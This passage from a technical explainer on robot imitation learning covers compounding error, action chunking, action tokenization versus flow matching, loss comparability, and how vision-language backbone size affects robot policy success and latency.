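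If A = 1.05, the factor in the theorem, and H = 100, errors grow by 1.05^100, or about 131 times, so the training error has to be about 131 times lower to compensate. The table shows how much more data a developer would need to go from a task of 100 steps to one of 200. The last column instead assumes that errors grow with the square of the task's length, as in the older result for discrete actions.

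| Exponent a | Errors grow 5% a step | Errors grow with the square of the length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131 times | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 17,000 times | 16 times |
| 0.3 | 12 million times | 100 times |
| 0.1 | 1.5 × 10²¹ times | 1 million times |

The lower rows are more realistic, because Lin and colleagues measured exponents of 0.08 to 0.32 for action error. With 5% growth and exponents that low, no developer could collect enough demonstrations for the longer task.

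A developer might not notice the problem in an ordinary scaling experiment. For a task of fixed length, A^H is constant, so execution error falls with more data at the same rate as training error. The developer could get an excellent curve for a two-second task and still not know how the robot would perform on a ten-second one.

Real robots' errors cannot grow by 5% a step throughout a task. Folding a shirt for one minute at 50 actions a second takes 3,000 steps, and growth of 5% a step would multiply an initial error by 1.05^3,000, or about 10⁶³. Robots do fold shirts, so either their errors grow much more slowly or their policies and data don't meet the theorem's assumptions.

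### Chunks and diffusion policies

Most modern robot policies are not simple in the theorem's sense. Simchowitz and colleagues show why this helps with an example system whose state is a single number. The learner doesn't know whether each step preserves or reverses the sign of a deviation. A smooth policy that reacts only to the current state has to compromise between the two possible corrections, and fails in one of the two cases. A policy that alternates between the corrections removes the deviation within two steps. A policy that picks one at random has an even chance of removing the deviation at each step, so the deviation has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten steps, though it will have grown if it does.

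Diffusion policies, which generate an action by repeatedly refining random noise, can vary their randomness with the state in this way, but they don't fully solve the problem. For a broad class of smooth random policies, the same authors prove that a version of the execution error that gives more weight to rare, large failures either grows exponentially or falls more slowly with extra data than the training error does.

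The researchers also ran several methods on a simulated version of their difficult system. With ordinary behaviour cloning, rollout error rose during training while error on held-out demonstrations fell. A diffusion policy did better, and executing its predictions in chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Random commands beat every learned policy because the system's stability kept the errors from random commands from building up. These results illustrate the theorem well, but the researchers designed the system to make imitation fail.

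*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a stable system, long enough action chunks keep the execution error within a fixed multiple of the training error, however long the task runs. While a chunk runs, the policy cannot react to a deviation and make it worse, and the system shrinks the deviation by itself. In a simplified example where the system removes 10% of the remaining deviation at each step and the policy's next reaction could enlarge it tenfold, a chunk of 22 steps is enough to cancel the enlargement, and a chunk of 44 steps would cancel a hundredfold one.

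This works only if the robot executes the chunk. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 100 demonstrations from an automated expert in a simulated task of hanging a tool on a frame. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while training the policy to predict further ahead mattered much less. The robot's commands were target positions for its gripper, and the fast conventional controller that tracked them provided the stability that the guarantee needs.

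Without such stability, chunking can make performance worse. Zhang and colleagues found that it failed badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, because the body drifted off course before the policy could react.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that in unstable systems, errors can grow as 2^H, where H is the number of steps, or by a factor of about a million in 20 steps. This holds even if the policy has a memory, outputs actions in chunks or randomizes its actions. The proof needs a state with enough dimensions, about 43 for a horizon of 100 steps. Only different data, or further interaction with the robot or the expert, can avoid this result.

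### Data that includes mistakes

The difficult systems are difficult because the demonstrations never show how to recover. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the recorded states are spread smoothly in every direction around the expert's usual path, the execution error of plain behaviour cloning grows only linearly with the horizon. This holds even for systems that are unstable on their own, provided the expert can stabilise them. It suggests that recordings of shirt folding are more useful when the sleeve sometimes slips and the demonstrator catches it.

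Zhang and colleagues propose a way to get such data that takes little extra effort. While the expert controls the robot, a computer adds random noise to each command but records the command the expert intended. The recordings therefore contain small errors followed by the expert's corrections. Their main guarantee is that when half of the demonstrations are noisy and half are clean, the squared execution error grows at most linearly with the horizon.

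On HalfCheetah, a single round of noisy demonstrations worked about as well as DAgger and DART, two methods that collect data over several rounds. The researchers could add large amounts of noise, around 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, as long as they recorded the clean commands. Training on the noisy commands instead failed badly. The researchers caution that random noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots, which limits its use for the tasks that need the most precision.

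DAgger avoids the theorem more directly, because its corrections come from states the learned policy has reached. This is a theoretical reason to build post-training on it, as many laboratories do. The survey *Physical AI* likewise concludes that success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot encounters.

Another approach is to reduce the policy's initial error. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) proposes training a policy on how the expert's actions change as well as on the actions themselves. The extra supervision reduces the policy's error, but the paper's bound on how far the robot strays still multiplies that error by a term that grows exponentially with time. If that term grew 5% a step, halving the policy's error would give the robot about 14 more steps before it strayed as far.

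### Do errors grow exponentially in practice?

The most direct measurements come from *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026). In twelve simulated tasks, Goyal added an error about the size of the policy's typical prediction error to one action, then compared the robot's path with that of an undisturbed run. In the main measurements, the robot replayed the remaining actions without reacting to the error.

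Errors grew quickly at first and then levelled off. On the six tasks where policies used eight-action chunks, the median growth over those eight steps was about 5% to 12% a step, at least as fast as the theorem's lower bound. Over 24 steps, the medians across all twelve tasks were only 0.6% to 2.6% a step, which would multiply an error by less than two. Extending the faster rates to 100 steps would greatly overestimate the error.

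These results are evidence against sustained exponential growth, but they also weaken the case for chunking. The guarantee from Zhang and colleagues assumes that the system shrinks errors while a chunk runs. Goyal found that, on each task, errors clearly shrank over 24 steps in at most 5.5% of the tested states and clearly grew in 3% to 31%. Letting the policy react at every step often stopped the growth but rarely reversed it. The policies had apparently not learned to recover, as expected when they train only on successful demonstrations. Each test disturbed the system only once, so the experiment doesn't show how errors from successive chunks add up. An error that stops growing can still be large enough to make the robot miss a grasp.

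Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, offer a reason why errors may grow mildly on many robot arms. If each command is an absolute target position and the arm reaches it almost immediately, the next state depends mostly on the command and very little on the previous state, so each command largely overwrites earlier errors. Under this assumption, they calculate that errors grow with the square of the horizon, as in the older result for words. The assumption suits an arm moving through free space better than one pushing a peg into a hole.

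The same researchers doubt that chunks help by reducing the number of decisions. They tested policies that choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. An older observation has had less time to be affected by the policy's own mistakes. In their worst-case analysis, single-step errors can grow as 2^H. Chunks of k actions and delays of k steps both have a limit of (k+1)^(H/k). For H = 100 and k = 50, that limit is about 2,600, compared with about 10³⁰ for single-step errors.

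The table shows some of their success rates on two sets of simulated tasks, Libero and Robomimic. In the last column, the policy picks a delay at random for each step.

| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 69% | 89% | 94% | 94% |
| Libero-10 | 20% | 89% | 87% | 89% |
| Robomimic Transport | 3% | 13% | 8% | 12% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28% | 75% | 52% | 72% |

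Libero-10 has longer tasks than Libero-90, so the first two rows come closest to testing the effect of task length. Single-step policies did far worse on the longer tasks, as expected if errors compound, while chunked policies did equally well on both. The tasks also differ in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop. A fixed delay matched or nearly matched chunking on Libero but not on Robomimic. The researchers attribute the rest of chunking's benefit to training on observations of many different ages, which works like averaging several models.

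Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* that compounding error is usually a secondary reason for using chunks of actions. The main reason, they argue, is that human demonstrators act on information the policy doesn't receive. For example, a person may pause for half a second before gripping a table leg. A policy that receives only the last two frames has no record of how long it has paused, so it may hover indefinitely. Executing a long chunk carries it through the pause.

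To test this, they replaced the human with a scripted expert whose actions depended only on what the policy could see. Across four simulated tasks, the best policies then responded to new observations at every step or almost every step. On a furniture-assembly task, they varied the number of demonstrations. With 100 demonstrations, even the policy trained on the scripted expert did best when it executed four actions at a time, a sign of compounding error. With 200 to 1,000, that advantage disappeared. Three rounds of human-guided corrections, each with 40 new demonstrations, only slightly changed the best number of actions to execute at a time.

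Giving the policy a longer memory had a larger effect. With 1,000 demonstrations from a less predictable scripted expert, policies that saw 12 to 20 past frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in 93.2% of attempts, compared with 90.6% for the best short-memory policy. In two real tasks, dispensing a single pill and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag, extending the memory from two frames to eight reduced the best chunk length from eight actions to two and raised the success rate. Each real-task result comes from 20 attempts.

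Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much a demonstrator relied on such hidden information and how much chunking helped, which seems to contradict this account. The amount of data may explain much of the disagreement. Lazzati and colleagues trained their Libero policies on 50 demonstrations per task, and Zhang and colleagues used 50 or 100 for the tool-hanging task. Zeng and colleagues also saw compounding error with 100 demonstrations, but it faded with 200.

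If that pattern holds more widely, compounding error is mostly a problem of small datasets, and ordinary scaling would reduce it without an exponential amount of data. But the evidence for the change at 200 demonstrations comes from one simulated task, and the scaling studies by Xiaomi, Toyota and others varied data or model size without systematically varying task length. A stronger test would train the same policy on increasing amounts of data and measure its success on tasks lasting ten seconds, one minute and ten minutes. If each longer task needed only modestly more data, developers could mostly ignore the theorem's worst case.

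## How a large model can output continuous actions

A vision-language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but a robot's motors need real numbers. Developers can round each number and treat it as a token, compress a whole movement into a few tokens, or add a second network that outputs the numbers directly. The choice affects how fast the robot reacts, how quickly the model trains and what its loss measures.

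For example, an arm with six joints and a gripper might receive 15 commands a second. Each command has seven values, so a one-second chunk has 105. In one such chunk, the elbow opens steadily from 40 to 64 degrees. Nearly all elbow positions in the training data lie between 20 and 100 degrees.

### Uniform bins

The simplest method divides each value's range into equal bins and uses the bin's number as a token. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) used 256 bins. For the elbow, each bin is then 0.31 degrees wide. Targets of 40, 41.7, 43.4 and 45.1 degrees become tokens 64, 69, 74 and 80, and the rounding error is at most 0.16 degrees.

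RT-2 outputs each action as a string of integers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127". One of its base models already had a token for every integer up to 1,000, so RT-2 reused those. For the other, it overwrote the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary. *OpenVLA* (2024) also overwrites the least-used tokens. It ignores the most extreme movements when setting each range, because a few outliers would make every bin wider.

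This method adds no parameters to the model. Training uses the ordinary next-token loss, so a developer can mix robot recordings and web data in one run. The drawback is that the method needs many tokens, 105 for the example chunk and 700 for a one-second chunk of two-armed shirt folding. The model normally generates them one at a time, with a full pass through the network for each.

High control rates also make training harder. At 15 commands a second, the elbow's token rises by five or six at each step, but at 50 it rises by only one or two for the same movement. The model can then get a low loss by almost copying the previous token, without learning where the elbow should go.

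Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the problem in *FAST* by having a small model predict a smooth curve through four given points. They sampled the same curves at 25 to 800 points. When the model used bins, its error rose steeply with the sampling rate, until it repeated its first value. On real robots, policies trained with bins made no progress on clearing a table at 20 commands a second or folding T-shirts at 50.

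### FAST: compressing the movement into fewer tokens

FAST, the method that Pertsch and colleagues propose, compresses a chunk in much the same way as JPEG compresses a photograph. For the example chunk, it works as follows:

1. Rescale each of the seven values so that its usual range runs from −1 to 1. The elbow's movement now runs from −0.5 to 0.1.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the elbow's 15 targets as a sum of 15 cosine waves. The first is flat and gives the average position, and each later one oscillates faster. The result is 15 coefficients, one per wave.
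3. Multiply the coefficients by 10 and round them. The elbow's become −8, −7, 0, −1 and then eleven zeros.
4. List the coefficients for all seven values, slowest waves first, and apply byte-pair encoding, which replaces common combinations with single tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024. Many language models use the same technique to split text.

The robot's software reverses these steps to recover the movement. Rounding is the only step that loses information, and in this example it shifts the elbow's path by about half a degree on average. That is a larger error than the bins give, but Pertsch and colleagues found comparable errors for the two methods on their own datasets. A larger multiplier reduces the error but produces more tokens.

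On a public dataset with the same dimensions as the example chunk, FAST reduced the average chunk from 105 tokens to 29, and on T-shirt folding from 700 to 53. The count stayed near 30 tokens per arm regardless of the control rate, which suggests it reflects the complexity of the movement more than the number of commands.

Other tokenizers replace the fixed cosine waves with a trained network, which can preserve more detail. *M²Tok* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured an average reconstruction error of 0.0055 for FAST and 0.0024 for its own learned tokenizer on simulated two-armed tasks.

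### Diffusion and flow matching

A policy can also output actions as real numbers instead of tokens. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) added an "action expert" with 300 million parameters to a vision-language model with three billion. The expert turns random noise into a chunk of actions over several steps, using a method called flow matching.

During training, a computer mixes each recorded chunk with noise, and the expert learns which direction leads from one to the other:

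a_t = t × ε + (1 − t) × a

loss = average of |v(a_t, t, o) − (ε − a)|²

Here a is the recorded chunk, ε is random noise of the same size, and t sets the mixture, from 0 (the clean chunk) to 1 (pure noise). The network's output is v, and o is the robot's current observation. The notation is from *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lv, Xing and colleagues, 2026). The π0 paper runs t in the opposite direction, and the sign of its printed target does not match its sampling rule.

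Suppose one elbow target is −0.5 after rescaling and the random noise for it is 1.1. At t = 0.5, the network receives their mixture, 0.3, and should output 1.1 − (−0.5) = 1.6. To generate an action, the policy starts at the noise value and takes ten steps, each subtracting a tenth of the network's output. If that output is always 1.6, each step subtracts 0.16, and the value after ten steps is −0.5.

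The output usually changes from step to step, because several movements may suit the same scene. If half of the demonstrators moved left around a cup and half moved right, the best initial output is an average of the two directions. As the noise shrinks, the partly formed chunk comes to resemble one of the two movements, and the remaining steps complete it. A different random start can produce the other movement. Diffusion policies work similarly, using a network that predicts the noise to remove at each step.

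π0 processes the images and the instruction only once per chunk, in 46 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. The ten passes through the small expert take another 27 milliseconds, because each pass updates the whole chunk of 50 commands at once.

### What each method costs

The table compares the methods on the example chunk. The time for bins is an estimate that assumes the same speed per token as π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs FAST tokens.

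| | Uniform bins | FAST | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 105 tokens | about 29 tokens | 105 real numbers |
| Precision | 1/256 of each value's range | depends on the rounding scale | no rounding |
| Network passes | 105 through the large model | about 29 through the large model | 1 through the large model, 10 through the small expert |
| Time per one-second chunk | 1.3 to 2.6 seconds | about 0.75 seconds | 0.07 to 0.1 seconds |

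With bins, the arm would need more than a second to plan each second of movement, and with FAST it still needs nearly a second. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg et al., 2025) found that π0-FAST took twice as long to clear a table as the paper's own model.

Faster decoding can narrow this gap. A variant of OpenVLA predicts all of its tokens in one pass but, as the survey *Physical AI* points out, it no longer explicitly models how the tokens depend on each other. *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025) describes a compromise that predicts the tokens together and then revises the uncertain ones. *FASTer* (2025) proposes generating tokens in blocks. To reduce the computation needed for flow matching, *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes starting from the robot's recent actions instead of random noise.

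### Why π0.5 uses both tokens and flow matching

Models that output actions as tokens train faster than models that use flow matching, but they run slower on the robot. Pertsch and colleagues trained π0-FAST, which outputs tokens, to match the performance of π0, which uses flow matching, in a fifth of the GPU hours. In a test on picking up and moving objects, π0-FAST also followed instructions more closely than π0, which often ignored them.

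Driess and colleagues think the cause is the new action expert. Its parameters start out random, so early in training it sends poor updates back to the vision-language model, which can damage what that model has already learned. Predicting actions as tokens avoids this because it uses the model's existing output layer and its original training loss. In one of their tests, they told the robot to put a spoon in a bin, but π0 picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

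π0's successor combines the two methods. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, trained the model for 280,000 steps using only tokens, with FAST for the actions. They then added an action expert and trained for another 80,000 steps on both losses:

loss = cross-entropy of the tokens + 10 × flow-matching loss

In use, π0.5 first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and the expert then generates the movement by flow matching. This produces continuous actions quickly, even though the model did most of its learning with tokens.

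Driess and colleagues turned this into a single training stage. The expert receives the vision-language model's internal features, but training the expert doesn't change that model, which learns from tokens and web data instead. Training with both outputs takes about 20% more computation, but π0 needed 7.5 times as many steps as the combined recipe to reach a similar level at clearing a table.

Completely freezing the vision-language model to protect it led to no successes, because web training had not given the model the features it needed to control a robot. Using bins instead of FAST as the training signal worked less well, but still better than training on continuous actions alone, so the tokens helped even though the robot never used them to move.

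The evidence for this recipe is good, but all of these experiments come from Physical Intelligence and its collaborators. On one public benchmark, the combined recipe scored 0.55, π0 scored 0.49 and π0-FAST scored 0.45, each ±0.09, so the ranking could be due to chance. A version that did not block the expert's adjustments also followed instructions well when training included web data, so some of the benefit may come from the web data rather than the blocking.

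### Why the losses are not comparable with a language model's

Language models and robot policies both have a loss that falls with more data, but their losses measure different things. A language model's loss, also called cross-entropy, is always measured in log probability and has a floor set by the unpredictability of text. Two laboratories that split text into tokens differently can convert their losses to a common unit, such as loss per character, because the splitting discards no information.

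Action tokens use cross-entropy too, but different tokenizers discard different amounts of detail. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ActionCodec*, write the average loss as a sum of two parts:

average loss = mismatch between the policy and the data + uncertainty in the tokens given the images and instruction

Training can remove only the mismatch. The uncertainty sets a floor on the loss, which depends on the tokenizer. A coarser tokenizer can lower this floor by merging different movements into the same token, which lowers the loss without improving the policy. Using bins at a high control rate also lowers the average loss per token, because each token is easy to guess from the previous one. A policy with a loss of 1.0 per token may therefore be better or worse than one with a loss of 2.0.

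Squared error, the usual measure for continuous actions, depends on how the developer rescales them. Suppose a policy misses an elbow target by 0.8 degrees. If the elbow's 80-degree range is mapped to −1 to 1, the error is 0.02 and the squared error is 0.0004. If a 160-degree range is mapped to the same interval, the same miss gives a squared error of 0.0001, a quarter as much.

Exponents are easier to compare than raw losses because multiplying every error by a constant does not change the exponent of a simple power law. But squaring the error doubles the exponent. If the typical error in degrees shrinks with an exponent of 0.1, its square shrinks with an exponent of 0.2. Generalist has not published its exponent, but it compares datasets by squared error. If the exponent is also for squared error, the robot's typical error shrinks with half that exponent.

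Squared error also ignores how errors change over time. An elbow that stays half a degree too high gets the same penalty as one that jumps between half a degree too high and half a degree too low, even though the second arm shakes. Lv and colleagues added a penalty based on smooth curves to π0.5's training without changing how the model generates actions. The model's average success rate on four real-robot tasks rose from 63.4% to 90.0%.

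The flow-matching loss instead measures errors in the predicted direction at many noise levels. Where several movements are reasonable, even a perfect network cannot reduce it to zero, because the mixture of chunk and noise does not determine which movement the demonstrator chose. The loss also depends on how often training uses each noise level, and π0's developers deliberately favoured the noisier ones.

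### GEN-0's two measures of error

Squared error penalises a policy for choosing one of two good movements. Generalist therefore reports a second measure for GEN-0, the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate it, the company draws several actions from the policy and places a bell curve of fixed width around each one. Averaging the curves gives a density q, and a single bell curve around the recorded action gives p. The estimate is then:

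reverse KL ≈ average over the policy's samples of [log q(sample) − log p(sample)]

The value is high when the policy's samples are far from the recorded action. For a given squared error, it is lower when the samples vary more.

The two measures can give conflicting results. For example, suppose a cup stands directly in front of the gripper, and half of the demonstrators move around it to the left (−1) and half to the right (+1). Going straight ahead (0) knocks the cup over. The table gives the results for four policies, with bell curves of width 1 and many samples from each policy.

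| Policy | Average squared error | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight into the cup | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Aims at the cup, with random jitter (variance 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| Picks left or right at random | 2.0 | 0.43 |
| Always goes left | 2.0 | 1.00 |

The policy that always hits the cup has the lowest squared error. Reverse KL partly corrects this by ranking picking a side at random above going straight. But it ranks the jittery policy best, even though that policy still aims at the cup, and ranks the policy that always goes left worst, even though that policy never hits the cup. This happens because each comparison uses only one recorded action, so it contains no information about the other good movement.

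Generalist finds that models with low squared error and low reverse KL tend to do better after supervised fine-tuning. Models with high squared error and low reverse KL tend to produce more varied actions, which the company says can help later reinforcement learning. The combined dataset that gave the worst squared error on dexterity fits this pattern, because its reverse KL was the second lowest of the eight. The model trained on another partner's skills data had the lowest value on both measures.

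A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning might therefore prefer the model with the higher prediction error. This weakens a scaling law based only on squared error, because part of the remaining error may be useful variety. But random jitter can produce the same pair of values, so only robot trials can show whether the variety is useful.

### The Compression Gap experiment

If tokens discard detail, they might also keep a policy from benefiting from improvements elsewhere in the model. Shiba tested this in *The Compression Gap* (April 2026) by giving policies better vision encoders, the networks that turn camera images into features. One group of policies generated actions by diffusion, and the other used OAT, a learned tokenizer that represents each chunk as eight tokens from a codebook of 1,000.

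Eight such tokens can carry at most

8 × log₂(1,000) ≈ 80 bits

of information per chunk. A basic result in information theory, the data processing inequality, implies that no more than 80 bits about the scene can reach the robot's actions through these tokens. Shiba argues that once the tokens reach this limit, a better encoder cannot help. A diffusion policy has no such fixed limit.

Shiba trained both kinds of policy in two sizes on the simulated Libero-10 tasks. Replacing ResNet-18, a small standard encoder, with SigLIP, which was trained on images and text from the web, changed the success rates as follows.

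| Policy | Size | ResNet-18 | SigLIP | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Smaller | 36.4% | 57.6% | 21.2 |
| Diffusion | Larger | 44.0% | 70.0% | 26.0 |
| OAT tokens | Smaller | 53.8% | 57.4% | 3.6 |
| OAT tokens | Larger | 48.0% | 58.4% | 10.4 |

Diffusion gained much more, but it also started lower. At the smaller size, the two methods were practically equal with SigLIP, so diffusion's large gain only closed the gap. The larger policies are better evidence for diffusion, which scored nearly 12 points higher there.

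Results were similar with two more encoders at the smaller size. Diffusion's success rate rose to 62.8% with SigLIP 2 and 63.8% with DINOv2, while the token policy's fell to 44.2% and 51.0%. A fixed limit would explain why better encoders stop helping the token policy, but not why its success rate falls below what it achieved with the weakest encoder.

Shiba then enlarged the codebook. If its capacity was the problem, a larger codebook should let the better encoder help more.

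| Codebook size | Bits per chunk | ResNet-18 | SigLIP | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | 53.8% | 57.4% | 3.6 |
| 1,920 | 87 | 42.6% | 57.8% | 15.2 |
| 4,375 | 97 | 54.6% | 58.6% | 4.0 |

SigLIP's gain over ResNet-18 rose with the middle codebook and disappeared again with the largest. It rose because the ResNet-18 policy got worse, while SigLIP's score hardly changed across the three codebooks. Shiba treats the middle codebook's result as causal evidence for the bottleneck, but the three results together do not support that conclusion.

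The experiment is also small. The policy networks have four or six layers, probably fewer than 20 million parameters, and learned from 50 demonstrations per task. Shiba reports each policy's best score from several checks during training, which tends to favour lucky results. Each check used 500 rollouts, so a score near 50% has a margin of about four points either way. That margin is too small to explain the main difference between diffusion and tokens. But Shiba leaves repeated training runs to future work, so nobody knows how much the scores vary between runs.

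The 80-bit limit applies only to OAT with this codebook. For the 105-value example chunk, bins could carry up to 840 bits. FAST's 29 tokens could carry 290 bits, and FAST can use more tokens for complicated movements. Shiba suggests that these methods may have the same problem but did not test them.

Results from Dong and colleagues suggest that capacity is not the main problem. They fine-tuned the same 2.2-billion-parameter vision-language model with different tokenizers on four sets of Libero tasks, including Libero-10. Success rates averaged 53.4% with bins, 90.6% with FAST and 95.5% with their own tokenizer, ActionCodec, even though bins have the most capacity. In smaller experiments, using more tokens per chunk made overfitting worse. On Libero-10 alone, the ActionCodec policy reached 90.6%, compared with 58.6% for Shiba's best token policy, so discrete tokens do not generally limit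 policies to scores near 60%.

Physical Intelligence's results suggest the opposite of Shiba's, since tokens helped the policy keep and use what its vision-language model had learned. The two findings can both be true. A very compact codebook may keep a policy from benefiting from a better encoder, while a model with billions of parameters may lose more from a poor training signal than from rounded actions. π0.5 avoids most of this trade-off because it uses tokens to train the large model but generates its final actions without them. Repeating Shiba's encoder upgrade on a model of that design, with several training runs for each encoder, would test whether better vision models improve robots at the scale developers now use.

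## Using compute already spent on language and video models

In an experiment close to that test, Yu, Liu and colleagues (*ScaleVLA*, November 2026) attached the same action network to six vision-language models with between 2 billion and 552 billion parameters. If robots do better with a larger model, robot developers can gain from scaling that language-model companies have already paid for.

### One action network, six backbones

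The largest backbone (the pretrained model inside a policy) was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. The other five backbones, from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2 families, had 2, 8 or 32 billion parameters.

The researchers froze each backbone so that robot training could not change it. They then trained an action head from scratch to generate chunks of movement from the backbone's internal features, using flow matching. Within each benchmark, every backbone had the same head design, demonstrations and training budget. Physical Intelligence had found that a policy with a frozen vision-language model never succeeded. Here even the frozen 2-billion-parameter backbones worked, so size cannot explain the difference. The explanation may be that ScaleVLA's head has four extra layers that rework the frozen features.

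The table gives success rates on four sets of simulated tasks. Libero-PRO changes the objects or surroundings in the Libero tasks without retraining the policy. RoboCasa uses kitchens that are not in the training data, and the DexJoCo tasks require two robot hands.

| Backbone | Libero | Libero-PRO | RoboCasa, 100 demonstrations per task | DexJoCo, varied objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 91.2% | 29.3% | 45.2% | 31.9% |
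| Cosmos-Reason2, 2 billion | 90.7% | 23.3% | 42.8% | 37.1% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 8 billion | 93.7% | 31.3% | 45.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 93.6% | 22.8% | 43.3% | 38.1% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 32 billion | 94.0% | 30.1% | not reported | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 552 billion | 96.1% | 45.1% | 54.9% | 42.1% |

The largest backbone did best on all four, but only the Libero results look like a scaling law. With Cosmos-Reason2 as the smaller model, Libero failures fell by about a third each time the backbone became 16 or 17 times larger, from 9.3% at 2 billion parameters to 6.0% at 32 billion and 3.9% at 552 billion.

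RoboCasa shows a different pattern. Moving from the small Qwen model to the large one lowered success by 1.9 percentage points, and moving from there to DeepSeek raised it by 11.6. On Libero-PRO, the first step lowered success by 6.5 points and the second raised it by 22.3. Either larger size starts to help somewhere between 32 and 552 billion parameters, or DeepSeek's model is better for reasons other than size. It comes from a different company, has different training data and a different architecture, and received more than twice as many input tokens per observation (568 against 212). A single model at the top of the range isn't enough to separate these explanations. A cleaner experiment would use several sizes from one family and plot robot success against pretraining compute.

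### Do larger backbones need fewer demonstrations?

For the best-known result in ScaleVLA, Yu and colleagues trained policies on 5 to 50 robot demonstrations per task from two Libero sets, Goal and Long. Goal tasks depend on understanding the instruction, and Long tasks chain several steps together.

| Demonstrations per task | Goal, 2 billion | Goal, 552 billion | Long, 2 billion | Long, 552 billion |
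|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.4% | 77.4% | 24.0% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 87.8% | 56.0% | 75.0% |
| 25 | 85.2% | 97.6% | 69.6% | 84.6% |
| 50 | 85.6% | 95.4% | 82.4% | 86.8% |

On Goal, the largest backbone scored 87.8% with ten demonstrations, while the smallest scored 85.2% with 25 and 85.6% with 50. Because the smallest barely improved after 25, a 2.5-fold saving in data is a fairer estimate than a fivefold one. On Long, the largest backbone needed 25 demonstrations to pass the smallest's score with 50, a twofold saving. With 50 demonstrations, the 8-billion-parameter backbone scored 87.2% on Long, slightly more than the largest.

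Training time explains part of the gap. All the policies in the table trained for 5,000 steps, which was too few for the small backbone. With five demonstrations per Goal task, its success rate rose from 39.4% at 5,000 steps to 69.6% at 40,000. The large backbone stayed near 77% however long it trained, so the gap shrank from 38 points to about 8. On Long, both kept improving, and the gap was 21 points after 20,000 steps. A factory with few demonstrations and plenty of GPU time could get much of the large backbone's benefit by training a small policy for longer.

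Yu and colleagues trained each policy only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The result most likely to replicate is the large advantage with five or ten demonstrations, which appears on both task sets.

### Plugging in a charger

Only one ScaleVLA experiment used a real robot. The robot's right arm had to pick up a phone charger and pass it to the left arm, which had to plug it into a power strip. The training data were 171 full demonstrations and 132 shorter recordings of the insertion, minus a few kept for validation.

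With the charger near its usual position, the policy with the largest backbone succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and the one with the smallest in 4. If the two were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 6% of the time. When the researchers moved the charger or the power strip, the policy with the largest backbone succeeded in 8 of 15 trials and the one with the smallest in 5.

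A third policy used the backbone of π0.5, which is far smaller than DeepSeek's 552-billion-parameter model but had already trained on large amounts of robot data. It succeeded in 8 of 10 and 7 of 15 trials. Over all 25 trials, DeepSeek's model succeeded 17 times, the small model with robot pretraining 15 times and the small model without it 9 times. Robot pretraining therefore improved results nearly as much as using a backbone hundreds of times larger. Yu and colleagues did not test a large backbone with robot pretraining, so their results don't show whether the two gains add up.

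All the failures near the usual position happened during insertion. The policies took similar times to grasp and hand over the charger, but the median insertion took 58 seconds with the largest backbone and 86 with the smallest. Better features seem to have helped the robot see exactly where the plug was relative to the socket.

Action prediction error did not reflect this difference. On demonstrations kept out of training, it averaged 0.0095 for the smallest backbone and 0.0094 for the largest. A developer choosing between them by this error would have picked the smallest because it needs less compute, and would have gotten half as many successful insertions.

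### What a 216-millisecond delay does

ScaleVLA takes a median of 216 milliseconds to turn an observation into an action chunk in the RoboCasa set-up. Suppose a robot needs 100 commands a second, the rate at which GEN-1.5 outputs them:

0.216 seconds × 100 commands a second ≈ 22 commands

The policy takes 216 milliseconds to compute a chunk of commands. Meanwhile the robot carries out 22 queued commands, so the first 22 commands in the new chunk are out of date when it arrives. If the policy then starts on the next chunk, the robot has to use the current one for another 216 milliseconds. Each chunk therefore needs at least 44 commands to avoid a gap, and the robot always acts on images between about 0.2 and 0.4 seconds old. In that time, a bottle on a conveyor belt moving at 30 centimetres a second travels 6 to 13 centimetres.

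On the charger robot, the median delay was 384 milliseconds. At 100 commands a second, this schedule would require 39 queued commands and at least 77 per chunk. ScaleVLA's chunks are too short for that, with between 8 and 30 commands depending on the test.

A separate action head keeps the delay from being much worse. As in π0, the large backbone runs only once per chunk. The head runs four flow-matching steps, which take about 70 milliseconds with any backbone, so a model with 276 times as many parameters as the smallest takes only 1.9 times as long (216 milliseconds against 115). The mixture-of-experts design also reduces the delay, as does skipping the second half of DeepSeek's network, which would otherwise generate text.

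The amount of hardware needed rises faster than the delay. The largest backbone ran on four H200s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips, while each of the others ran on one. Most robots could not carry four such chips, so they would need a reliable connection to a server.

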